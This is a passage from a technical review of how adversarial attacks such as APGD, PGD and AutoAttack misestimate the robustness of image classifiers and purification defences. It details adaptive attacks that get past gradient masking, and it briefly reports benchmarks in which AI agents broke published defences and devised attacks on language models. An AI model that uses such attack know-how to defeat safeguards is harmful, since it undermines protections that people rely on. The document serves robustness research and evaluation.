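An evaluation that uses only APGD, in either form or both, cannot raise this warning. The evaluator would see a robust accuracy of 32% or 40% for the k-winners-take-all network, which looks like an ordinary result for a moderately robust model. The full ensemble's figure is also much too high, but it comes with the warning. The absence of a warning is weaker evidence, because the gradients may be fine or Square Attack may have failed as well.

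### Training on the attack used for testing

Most robust networks are trained on images perturbed by PGD, and evaluators then test them with PGD or its close variant APGD. A network could learn to resist this kind of search in particular and so look more robust than it is.

Networks trained with a single-step attack can resist that attack but fail against stronger ones. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a vision transformer trained for 57 rounds with the fast gradient sign method had 52% robust accuracy under that method but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines this collapse as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training, and shows that it also happens with a different single-step attack. PGD exposes the failure easily, so it mainly misleads evaluators who use a weaker attack.

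There is much less evidence that networks overfit to multi-step PGD. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested for this overfitting in a network that had recovered from such a collapse by training on PGD examples. The network's robust accuracy was 39.41% under 50-step PGD, 41.05% under a Carlini–Wagner attack and 38.68% under FAB. If it had learned to resist only PGD, its accuracy should have been far lower under the other two attacks.

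GAIRAT uses PGD to weight training images as well as to make them. According to *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), it counts the PGD steps needed to fool the model on each image and gives more weight to images that need fewer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) found that the resulting networks were vulnerable to an attack that rescales the logits. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that PGD became stronger on GAIRAT and a similar method, MAIL, as the logits were multiplied by larger numbers. Atzmon and colleagues' network needed the opposite correction. Multiplying the logits concentrates the weights wᵢ on the strongest wrong class, which suggests that PGD had been targeting too many classes at once.

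The 2022 paper suggests that earlier methods "tend to be designed to increase the robustness against PGD". This may well be true, and it can happen without the network overfitting. If researchers try many ideas and keep those that score well under PGD, they will select some that merely make PGD fail. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low-quality training images can also inflate robust accuracy under PGD compared with AutoAttack.

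One result in the 2026 SDM comparison counts against a simple version of the overfitting theory. APGD overestimated the robustness of plain adversarial training much less than that of the other three defences. The training attack alone cannot explain this difference, because all four defences trained on ten-step PGD with the same step size.

Liu and colleagues also retrained their 2025 defences on examples from SDM instead of PGD. For TRADES (another variant of adversarial training), MART, HAT and LOAT, robust accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points under SDM and 3.8 points under APGD-CE. If the networks had mainly learned to resist the attack they trained on, they should have improved more against SDM. The average difference between the two attacks grew from 3.2 to 5.2 points, so replacing PGD in training made APGD-CE a less accurate test. The results come from one set of networks, without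 repeated training runs, but they suggest that checking that a defence was trained on a different attack does not make APGD-CE safe to rely on.

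## How the choice of attack changes the ranking of defences

Many evaluators would accept scores a few points too high if the defences were still ranked correctly. The ranking is correct only if the attack overestimates the robustness of all the defences by similar amounts.

### When two defences swap places

Let r_A and r_B again be the true robust accuracies of defences A and B, and m_A and m_B the attack's overestimates. If A is really the more robust of the two, the attack still puts B ahead whenever

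m_B − m_A > r_A − r_B

Suppose defence A has a true robust accuracy of 50% and defence B has 48%. An attack that overestimates both by 3 points gives 53% and 51%, which preserves the order and the 2-point gap. An attack that overestimates A by 1 point and B by 5 has the same average error, but it gives 51% and 53%, which ranks B first.

If we knew that every overestimate lay between 2 and 3 points, we could trust any measured lead of more than one point. The same would be true if they all lay between 12 and 13.

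AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too, so its rankings are not proofs either. To prove that A is more robust than B, we need a proven lower bound for A that is higher than B's measured score. Such proofs are rare, but one MNIST digit classifier has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. The other eight MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested all scored 92.83% or less under AutoAttack, so this classifier is certainly the most robust of the nine on that test set. Under APGD-CE alone, a different model would have ranked first with 99.10%, but it scored 90.85% under AutoAttack.

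### Why the top score is the most suspect

A defence can top a ranking because it is robust or because it is unusually hard for the chosen attack to break. If several defences are equally robust, the one whose robustness is most overestimated ranks first.

We can put a number on this with a simple model. Suppose a developer tries many versions of a defence and keeps the one with the highest score. The true robust accuracies and the overestimates vary independently, each with a normal distribution, and their standard deviations are σ_r and σ_m. On average, the share of the winner's lead over the typical version that comes from overestimates is

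σ_m² / (σ_r² + σ_m²)

If true robustness and the attack's overestimates both have a standard deviation of one point, overestimates make up half of the top-scoring version's lead. The top scorer among 100 versions would then score about 3.5 points above the average but be only about 1.8 points more robust. With a perfect attack, the top scorer would be 2.5 points more robust than the average. If true robustness varies only half as much between versions, overestimates make up 80% of the lead.

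When a whole field uses the same attack, developers repeatedly select for defences that score well against it, because they publish their best-scoring versions and build on each other's work. Croce and colleagues saw the same danger with AutoAttack, which is partly why their leaderboard accepts results from other attacks.

Developers also select within a single training run, saving many versions of a network and keeping the one that best resists a quick attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked networks whose robustness collapsed while they trained on a single-step attack. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 training batches, but accuracy under three-step PGD rose, reaching 86%. A developer choosing by the three-step attack would have kept a network that had lost its robustness. Even ten steps were not enough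 in one run, where accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images although the network was no longer robust on the test set.

Running AutoAttack on the version that ranked best under a single attack corrects that version's score, but the developer may already have discarded a better one.

### Twenty-five defences from 2020

Croce and Hein listed separate scores for each part of AutoAttack on 25 CIFAR-10 models with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Here are the five that did best under APGD-CE:

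| Rank under APGD-CE | APGD-CE | AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.48% | 0.00% | 25 |
| 2 | 71.40% | 36.45% | 17 |
| 3 | 69.62% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 4 | 64.42% | 36.64% | 16 |
| 5 | 61.74% | 59.53% | 1 |

The model that ranked first under APGD-CE had no robustness at all, and the model that ranked first under AutoAttack came fifth. The four models ahead of it were all among the five whose robustness APGD-CE overestimated most, as expected, because ranking by a score favours models with inflated scores. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues ranked tenth under AutoAttack but 19th under APGD-CE, behind nine models that ranked below it under AutoAttack.

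Kendall's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It equals 1 for identical rankings, 0 for rankings that agree on half the pairs, and −1 for opposite rankings. Twenty-five models make 300 pairs. APGD-CE reversed AutoAttack's order for 116 of them, so the correlation between the two rankings is (184 − 116) / 300, or about 0.23.

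The original papers tested these models with whatever attacks their developers chose. Ranking the models by those published figures reverses 96 pairs and gives a correlation of 0.36. Using APGD-CE on every model would therefore have produced a slightly worse ranking than using no common attack.

The same calculation for each part of AutoAttack gives very different results:

| Attack used alone | Pairs reversed, of 300 | Kendall correlation with AutoAttack | AutoAttack score of the attack's top model |
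|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 116 | 0.23 | 0.00% |
| APGD-T | 3 | 0.98 | 59.53% |
| FAB-T | 24 | 0.84 | 59.53% |
| Square Attack | 109 | 0.27 | 0.26% |

APGD-T ranked only three pairs of models in the opposite order from AutoAttack, and AutoAttack's scores for the models in those pairs were 0.03, 0.19 and 0.73 points apart. FAB-T reversed 24 pairs. Of these, 22 involved one model on which FAB-T failed badly, leaving it with 58.13% robust accuracy where AutoAttack left 0.26%.

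The table makes APGD-T look somewhat better than it is. AutoAttack includes all four attacks, and APGD-T is usually the strongest of them on CIFAR-10, so it largely determines the AutoAttack score it is compared with. On the nine MNIST models, where Square Attack was usually stronger, APGD-T ranked five of the 36 pairs of models in the opposite order from AutoAttack, and its correlation with AutoAttack was 0.72.

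### Leaving out the broken defences

The 2020 collection may overstate how often APGD-CE misranks defences today, because it included several that barely worked, and such defences may be rarer on current leaderboards. APGD-CE overestimated seven of the 25 models by more than ten points. Without those seven, it reverses only seven of the remaining 153 pairs, the correlation rises to 0.91, and both APGD-CE and AutoAttack rank the same model first. Five of the seven reversals involve a single model, which APGD-CE overestimated by 8.7 points. The models in the other two pairs are 0.13 and 0.83 points apart.

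So APGD-CE ranks ordinary adversarially trained models quite well, but we needed AutoAttack to find the seven models to leave out. One of them scored 89.48% under APGD-CE, which might have looked implausibly high, but three others scored between 56% and 60%, much like the best genuine defences of the time.

### Rankings of newer models

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 models from the top of RobustBench's leaderboards. Their results let us repeat the calculation for APGD-CE with stronger defences:

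| Dataset | Models | Pairs reversed | Kendall correlation with AutoAttack | Overestimates, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 of 45 | 0.91 | 2.02 to 6.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 2 of 28 | 0.86 | 3.05 to 5.46 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 1 of 55 | 0.96 | 1.73 to 8.93 |

The results are far better than in 2020, but APGD-CE still ranked the wrong model first on CIFAR-10. This model, which blends a very accurate classifier with a robust one, scored 74.59% under APGD-CE but 68.06% under AutoAttack, which put it third. APGD-CE overestimated its robustness by 6.53 points, compared with 2.02 to 2.96 points for the other nine models. When Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks, the model dropped to 67.07% and fifth place, so AutoAttack had ranked it too high as well.

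Xie and colleagues also designed an attack that runs once for 100 steps and maximises the gap in probability between the most probable wrong class and the correct one. All 29 models ranked in the same order under this attack as under AutoAttack. Using a single attack therefore does not always produce the reversals seen under APGD-CE.

The order was much less stable on new images. Xie and colleagues took five of the ImageNet models and measured how often an attack failed to change their predictions on photographs from the web. Under PGD with cross-entropy, a blended model ranked first by 6.7 points. Under AutoAttack, run on 10,000 of the photographs, it ranked third, and all five models were within 1.3 points of each other. The two attacks ranked four of the ten pairs of models in opposite orders. When the true differences are this small, the order under PGD depends largely on how much it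 overestimates each model's robustness.

Even the full AutoAttack can make a change that lowers robustness look like an improvement. *MeanSparse* (2024) proposes an operator that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. In April 2026, RobustBench listed a CIFAR-10 network with this operator at 75.28% under AutoAttack, 1.57 points above the same network without it. But a version of APGD adapted to the operator lowered the score to 73.10%, 0.61 points below the unmodified network's AutoAttack score. The adapted attack uses Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, which replaces a step that blocks gradients with a smooth substitute when computing the gradients. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, an apparent gain of 2.11 points became a loss of 0.41 points under the same kind of adapted attack.

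The MeanSparse paper reported that a significant improvement remained under an adaptive version of PGD. The leaderboard's lower figures are still upper bounds, so they don't prove that the operator does harm, but they remove the evidence that it helped these two networks. They also show that APGD adapted to the defence can be more informative than all of AutoAttack.

Pan and Yao's benchmark trains every method with the same network and data, which removes two differences that complicate leaderboard comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a fast training method called LIET ranked first under 50-step PGD, with 55.97% accuracy. Slower, multi-step adversarial training with averaged weights ranked eighth, with 54.17%. Under AutoAttack, the slower method ranked first, with 50.49%, and LIET ranked third, with 49.99%. Across all 21 methods, 25 of 210 pairs were in a different order under the two attacks, and the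 correlation between the two rankings was 0.76.

The standard deviation across seeds was below 0.2 points for all four figures, so random variation between training runs does not explain why those two methods swapped places. More training runs would only have made an evaluator using PGD more confident in the wrong ranking. This is indirect evidence about relying on APGD alone, because plain PGD is a different attack. Hesse and colleagues' comparison of simpler attacks with AutoAttack is also indirect evidence.

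Pan's 2026 paper adds a new method to the same benchmark. The method beats LIET by 0.46 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 1.34 points under 50-step PGD. A developer who relied on PGD to choose between the two would have picked LIET, which is the weaker defence under AutoAttack.

### Level, order and size of improvement

People use robust accuracy to judge how robust a defence is, to rank it against others, or to measure how much a change has improved it. A single attack is not equally good for all three purposes.

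A single gradient attack such as APGD-CE can show that a defence is weak, but not that it is robust. If the attack reduces a defence's accuracy to 5%, nobody needs to run another. If the accuracy stays high, it may be close to the defence's true robust accuracy or nearly 90 points above it.

Large overestimates need not change a ranking if they are similar across defences. Without the two blended models, the overestimates in Xie and colleagues' results differ by up to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on ImageNet and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. As a rough guide, APGD-CE cannot reliably rank two ordinary defences whose scores differ by less than that. These margins come from a handful of models, so they are probably too small. Including the blended models raises them to 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on ImageNet.

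Adjacent models on a leaderboard are often even closer. In the same results, seven of the nine gaps between adjacent CIFAR-10 models were smaller than 0.9 points under AutoAttack. APGD-CE still put most of these neighbours in the right order because it happened to overestimate their robustness by almost equal amounts. Pan's results suggest that this may be partly because a weaker attack misses many of the same adversarial examples on different networks. Networks trained with different methods mostly resisted AutoAttack on the same images, except for those whose robustness had collapsed.

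Rankings also seem more reliable under an l2 limit. APGD-CE correctly ranked all five l2 models for CIFAR-10 that Croce and Hein tested, though it overestimated their robust accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

APGD-CE alone can sometimes show that a new defence is weaker than an older one, without any assumption about overestimates. AutoAttack includes APGD-CE, so a defence's score under AutoAttack cannot be higher than its score under APGD-CE, apart from small random differences between runs. If a new defence scores lower under APGD-CE than an older one does under AutoAttack, it will also score lower under AutoAttack. In the 2020 collection, APGD-CE would have been enough to rule out 19 of the 24 rivals to the model that ranked first under AutoAttack. Ruling out the other five would have required stronger attacks.

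The size of an improvement is the hardest to measure, and can be badly wrong even when the defences are ranked correctly. On ImageNet, APGD-CE and AutoAttack both ranked a blended model first, but its lead over the next model was 8.0 points under APGD-CE and 1.1 under AutoAttack. MART's advantage over plain adversarial training shrank similarly.

Errors in a single attack's estimates matter most when the improvement is small. If the attack's overestimates of robustness before and after a change differ by half a point, a true gain of ten points is measured as 9.5 or 10.5, but a true gain of half a point is measured as zero or one. Gains of that size are common. Pan's method, for example, beat the best earlier fast method in the benchmark by 0.35 points under AutoAttack.

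A single attack is more reliable for comparing two defences when the difference between them is unlikely to affect how well the attack works. Xie and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller network from the same paper on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-10, the larger network led by 3.26 points under APGD-CE and 3.39 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it led by 4.05 and 3.89 points. APGD-CE overestimated each network's robust accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points, but the larger network's lead under APGD-CE was within 0.2 points of its lead under AutoAttack on both datasets.

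## Defences that use randomness or purification

AutoAttack is at least as strong a test as a single gradient attack on most defences, but it can be weaker on those that add random noise to the image or clean it up with a generative model before classifying it. On several of these, plain PGD with averaged gradients leaves a much lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack does. RobustBench generally excludes such defences, so evaluators have to choose an attack themselves.

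### Averaging over a random defence

A randomised defence gives a different output, and a different gradient, each time it runs on the same image. An attack that follows a single gradient is partly following noise. Expectation over Transformation (EoT) uses the average of n gradients instead:

g = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇L(x, y; ωₖ)

Here ωₖ stands for the random choices the defence makes in run k. Averaging divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n but multiplies the computation needed for every attack step by n.

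Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss at an average rate of 0.1, but the measured rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the noise is normally distributed, one run gives the correct sign 63% of the time. Averaging 5 runs raises this to 77%, 20 runs to 93%, and 100 runs to almost 100%. These percentages are also how often an l-infinity attack would move the pixel the right way.

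Many evaluations average 20 gradients at each attack step, but *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) averages 5. Both attacks are called "PGD+EoT", although the 20-gradient version computes four times as many gradients per step.

Randomness also makes a successful attack less conclusive. If a defence randomly misclassifies an image in 10% of runs, ten separate runs have a 65% chance of including at least one error. An evaluator who counted any error as a successful attack could underestimate the defence's robustness, which cannot happen with a fixed model. To avoid this, evaluators usually report average accuracy over repeated runs.

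### Cleaning the image first

Purification defences pass each image through a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like, and then classify the result. The best-known one, DiffPure (Nie and colleagues, 2022), uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images a little at a time. DiffPure first adds noise on purpose:

xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

The number ᾱ starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the noise increases. DiffPure stops at step 100 of the usual 1,000, where ᾱ is about 0.9 under a common noise schedule. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation equivalent to about 43 brightness levels, five times the attacker's usual limit of 8. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes but leave enough of the picture for the diffusion model to restore.

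Adding the noise takes a single random draw, but removing it takes 100 passes through the diffusion model. A white-box attacker has to compute a gradient through all of them, and EoT repeats this for every sample. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure with 200 steps of PGD and 20 samples per step. For each image, this takes

200 steps × 20 samples × 100 passes = 400,000 forward passes

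through the diffusion model, plus the backward passes and the classifier's own computation. AutoAttack needs 7,827 forward passes for an image that survives on an ordinary classifier, about a fiftieth as many.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, report that one experiment with 200 steps, 20 samples and 30 passes per gradient took almost ten days on an A100 GPU. At the same speed, the experiment would take about a month with 100 passes per gradient.

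The defence may not need that many passes. Li and colleagues found that with a faster sampling method, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 cleaning steps and 42.2% with five. The other 95 steps slowed the defence and greatly increased the computation needed to test it, without making it more robust. With five steps, the attack takes 20,000 passes through the diffusion model.

### Approximate gradients

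Computing time is not the only obstacle. To calculate an exact gradient in the usual way, a computer has to store intermediate results from every pass, and Lee and Kim could fit only 20 cleaning steps into 40 GB of memory. Evaluators have tried several ways around this:

- Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) replaces the purifier with a simple substitute when computing gradients.
- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving an equation numerically, which introduces errors.
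- A surrogate process cleans the image in fewer, larger steps, so that its gradients fit in memory.
- Gradient checkpointing stores some of the results and recomputes the rest, which gives the exact gradient but takes longer.

Li and colleagues list the results of these methods on DiffPure for CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255:

| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
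| Adjoint method, from the original paper | 71.29% |
| Checkpointing, with a less thorough search | 53.52% |
| Surrogate process, from Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Checkpointing, 200 steps and 20 samples | 45.83% |

Doubling the number of steps or samples in the last attack changed the result by less than half a point, which is within random variation.

The original evaluation overestimated DiffPure's robust accuracy by at least 25 points. More gradient attacks with the adjoint method would not have fixed this, because they would have used the same poor gradients. In Lee and Kim's tests, another purification defence, DISCO, had 47.18% robust accuracy under BPDA and zero under attacks that used its exact gradients.

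### PGD with EoT against AutoAttack

Lee and Kim also compared PGD+EoT with AutoAttack on DiffPure and on ADP, an earlier purification defence. Both attacks averaged 20 gradients per step:

| Limit on CIFAR-10 | Defence | PGD+EoT | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | ADP | 33.48% | 59.53% |
| l2, 0.5 | DiffPure | 79.45% | 81.70% |
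| l2, 0.5 | ADP | 73.32% | 79.57% |

Li and colleagues found a similar difference under the l-infinity limit when they used exact gradients and a five-step version of DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 42.2% under PGD+EoT and 62.7% under AutoAttack. Under an l2 limit of 1.0, the figures were 60.8% and 63.9%. An evaluator who chose AutoAttack because it is the standard test would have overestimated DiffPure's l-infinity robustness by about 20 points.

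Here, "AutoAttack" refers to its version for randomised models, which runs two attacks instead of the usual four. Both are untargeted APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss, and each runs for 100 iterations. With 20 samples per step, they compute 4,000 gradients for an image that survives both, the same number as PGD with 200 steps and 20 samples per step. The difference in strength therefore does not come from the total amount of computation, though it may matter that each APGD run had half as many steps.

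FAB and Square Attack would probably not have helped. Lee and Kim tried each separately on their own improved purification defence. Its robust accuracy was 89.18% under FAB and 89.38% under Square Attack, barely below its clean accuracy of 90.16%, compared with 55.82% under PGD+EoT. Square Attack keeps a change if the model's scores get worse, so on a randomised defence it may often keep changes when the scores got worse only by chance.

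Li and colleagues suggest that randomness interferes with APGD's automatic step size. They did not test this, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose every step truly raises the loss by 1, but each measurement of the loss has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two measurements then has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a step appears to raise the loss only 64% of the time. APGD halves its step size if this figure is below 75%. At the first checkpoint of a 100-iteration run, about 14 of 22 steps would appear to raise the loss, fewer than the 17 required, so APGD would probably halve its step size even though every step had helped.

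When APGD halves its step size, it also returns to the point with the highest measured loss, which may be highest only because of randomness in the measurement. PGD with a fixed step size avoids both problems because it uses only the gradient, not the value of the loss.

### Different attacks in the same table

On adversarially trained models, AutoAttack is usually stronger than PGD, so the choice of attack can decide which kind of defence looks better. Lee and Kim ran both on CIFAR-10 models with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture. These are the results for an l-infinity limit of 8/255:

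| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 66.01% | 63.38% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim's purification | 55.82% | 70.47% | 55.82% |

Lee and Kim's defence beats adversarial training by 7 points under AutoAttack but trails it by 10 under PGD. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) describes the same reversal and notes that evaluators typically rely on the worst-case result.

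Many papers therefore score adversarially trained models with AutoAttack and purification with PGD+EoT. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025) do this in *DDAD*, arguing that PGD overestimates the robustness of adversarially trained models because they were trained on PGD examples. There is little evidence that networks overfit to multi-step PGD, but AutoAttack does give these models lower scores than PGD does.

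There is a good case for using different attacks for different defences. Attacks usually err by missing adversarial examples, so the lowest reliable score for each defence is the best available estimate of its robustness. Using the same attack on every defence would be consistent, but it would favour any defence it works poorly against.

The lowest known score may be close to the true robustness of one defence and far above that of another. Researchers have attacked adversarially trained models for years, and additional attacks often lower their AutoAttack scores only slightly. DiffPure's score, however, fell from 71% to 46% in two years as attacks improved. If a table shows purification several points behind adversarial training, that ranking is fairly safe, because a better attack on purification would only widen the gap. But a better attack could easily remove a slight lead for purification.

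In Lee and Kim's l2 results, the choice of attack changes which type of defence scores higher. Their purification had 83.59% robust accuracy under PGD+EoT, while the best adversarially trained model of similar size had 78.80% under AutoAttack. Purification is 4.8 points ahead when each defence is scored by its lower figure, but an adversarially trained model led by 2.6 points under PGD alone.

*DDAD* proposes a defence that leads its own results table. The defence takes images in batches of 100, uses a statistical test to decide whether each batch looks adversarial, and sends suspicious batches through a denoiser. Its CIFAR-10 robust accuracy is 67.53% under an l-infinity limit, against 63.38% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues ran PGD+EoT and AutoAttack, both adapted to the full defence, and reported the lower score. But the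 four-point lead still depends on how well they attacked their own defence. That is a weak guarantee, because outsiders have often broken defences whose developers had tested them with adaptive attacks.

The effort put into the attack can also vary within a single table. For ImageNet, *DDAD* follows Lee and Kim and attacks purification defences with 20 steps of PGD instead of 200. DiffPure scores 38.71% under this shorter attack, while the best adversarially trained model scores 34.96% under AutoAttack. The order is reversed in Lee and Kim's own ImageNet table, which uses PGD for both. There, the corresponding adversarially trained model scores 39.11%, slightly above DiffPure.

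Heavy compute requirements also lead to small samples. Lee and Kim tested purification on 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points for DiffPure. Their published error of 1.44 points measures only the variation between runs on the same images.

### The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds random noise to each copy and enlarges them again. A network processes all the copies together, and small classifiers attached to its intermediate layers each produce scores for every class. An operation called CrossMax combines the scores:

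1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, output the third-highest result across the layers.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence makes it hard for one badly fooled layer to determine the output. They reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The defence's gradients also seemed meaningful, because following them from a blank image towards "cat" produced catlike features, as researchers had previously seen with robust models.

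In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained a version of the defence with the official code and attacked it on 100 test images, repeating each attack ten times. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under plain PGD with 500 steps, so the single, simpler attack was stronger.

They then adapted PGD to the defence. CrossMax was masking the gradients, so they attacked a copy of the model that simply averaged the layers' scores, then tested the resulting images on the real defence. They also averaged gradients with EoT. Finally, they tried up to 400 steps and 100 EoT samples, and replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the difference between logits.

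| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD through the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more samples and a new loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapted APGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Adapted PGD and APGD together | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The adapted APGD also used the copy without CrossMax, with 100 EoT samples per step. It started with a perturbation limit three times the allowed size, reduced it to twice the allowed size, and used the allowed size for the last 40% of its iterations. APGD includes this schedule as an option, but it is off by default. On CIFAR-10, the attack left 15.3% accuracy after 100 steps and 13.8% after 1,000.

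Removing CrossMax from the attacked copy lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 21 points with no extra gradients per step. Adding the adapted APGD to the adapted PGD lowered it by only 0.4 points, so on this defence adapting one attack mattered far more than adding a second. The adapted APGD's strong result suggests that APGD can still work against noise if the attacker averages enough gradients.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues point out two tests that could have warned the developers. The first was to plot the loss around an image. The plot showed sharp spikes, which became smoother when they switched off the randomness or averaged it out. The second was to retrain the model's final layer so that every test image had an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but the original evaluation found only 60%.

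Adaptive attacks can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In the first version of the report on this defence, a bug let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found that each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The corrected PGD attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate program then tests them against the original defence and data.

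### Automating adaptive attacks

To build an adaptive attack, an expert must read the defence's code, find what blocks the gradients and replace it. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used only known techniques and argue that breaking a defence is now mainly a matter of applying them thoroughly. That makes breaking defences a natural task to automate.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break defences. AI agents received the code for 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent had to produce adversarial versions of 1,000 images, and succeeded if the defence's accuracy on them was less than half its accuracy on the clean images. Assembling the benchmark was laborious because the researchers could not get the code for most of the 211 suitable papers running within a few hours.

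The agents worked in four stages: running the defence on an image, making it differentiable so that they could compute gradients, carrying out a one-step attack, and extending that attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences in the first version of the study, completed the first stage on 31 of the 51, the second on 22, the third on 13 and the last on 11. It therefore failed most often on ordinary programming, before it reached the attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

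The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports improved results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the exercises, and all the agents together broke 37% and 87%, respectively.

The success threshold is crude. By this standard, Li and colleagues broke the five-step version of DiffPure, whose accuracy fell from 92.5% to 42.2%, but narrowly failed to break the original version, whose accuracy fell from 90.49% to 45.64% under their strongest attack. The agents' attacks could therefore still help correct inflated scores, even if their success rate on the benchmark is low.

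AI agents have also improved a lot since mid-2025, so they can probably do more now than these figures show. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods under a fixed computing budget. The agents did significantly worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on.

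## Cheaper evaluations that miss less

Evaluators who cannot run AutoAttack on every model have better options than a single gradient attack. For defences without randomness, they can skip steps that cannot change the result, run more steps on the inputs where an attack is most likely to succeed, or combine attacks more efficiently.

### Stopping early without losing anything

An attack can stop working on an input as soon as the model misclassifies it, but many PGD implementations keep going. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues note that the versions in three popular libraries never check for success during a run. On the twelve robust models they tested, a successful attack took a median of only two or three steps.

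One of these models, a vision transformer for ImageNet, classifies 72.54% of 50,000 clean images correctly and has 42.70% robust accuracy under PGD. Running 1,000 PGD steps on every correctly classified image would take 36.3 million steps. Stopping on each image once the attack succeeds reduces this to 21.4 million, nearly all of them on images that PGD never breaks.

Doldo and colleagues found a way to stop attacking many of those images early. PGD with a fixed step size computes each new point from the current one alone, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it will repeat the same loop for ever.

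In the two-pixel example, the pixels start at brightness 100 and 200, and each can change by at most 8. PGD starts at the original image and changes each pixel by 2 at every step, within that limit. Suppose the loss always rises as the first pixel gets brighter, and peaks when the second pixel reaches 205. The image is (108, 204) after four steps, (108, 206) after five and (108, 204) again after six. A run of 1,000 steps would spend the other 994 alternating between these two points.

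Cycle detection stores a short numerical fingerprint of each point and stops the attack when one recurs. On the ImageNet transformer, it cut the number of steps from 21.4 million to 2.2 million without changing robust accuracy.

The saving varies a lot between models. It was about 90% or more on eight of the twelve, with a maximum of 96%, and between 42% and 46% on two others. It was under 2% on the last two, both for CIFAR-100, because PGD rarely repeated a point within 1,000 steps. The saving is smaller for shorter runs. With a budget of 100 steps, cycle detection removed 20% to 60% of the steps in several cases.

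The method works only with a fixed step size and without momentum or randomness, so it cannot be used with APGD or on randomised defences. It also does not make PGD any stronger. Doldo and colleagues' PGD results were within 3 points of RobustBench's figures on CIFAR-10, but only within 7 on CIFAR-100.

### Does plain PGD beat APGD?

Doldo and colleagues go further and argue that "PGD alone is often a more powerful attack than APGD". They compared the two on seven models, with up to 500 iterations per image for each attack:

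| Model | Dataset | APGD | PGD | PGD's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving_edm | CIFAR-100 | 56.48% | 45.02% | 11.46 |
| Improving_trades | CIFAR-100 | 51.01% | 40.30% | 10.71 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 0.22 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.46% | 38.93% | −0.47 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 11.04 |
| Network by Carmon and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 69.35% | 62.02% | 7.33 |
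| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 58.38% | 59.61% | −1.23 |

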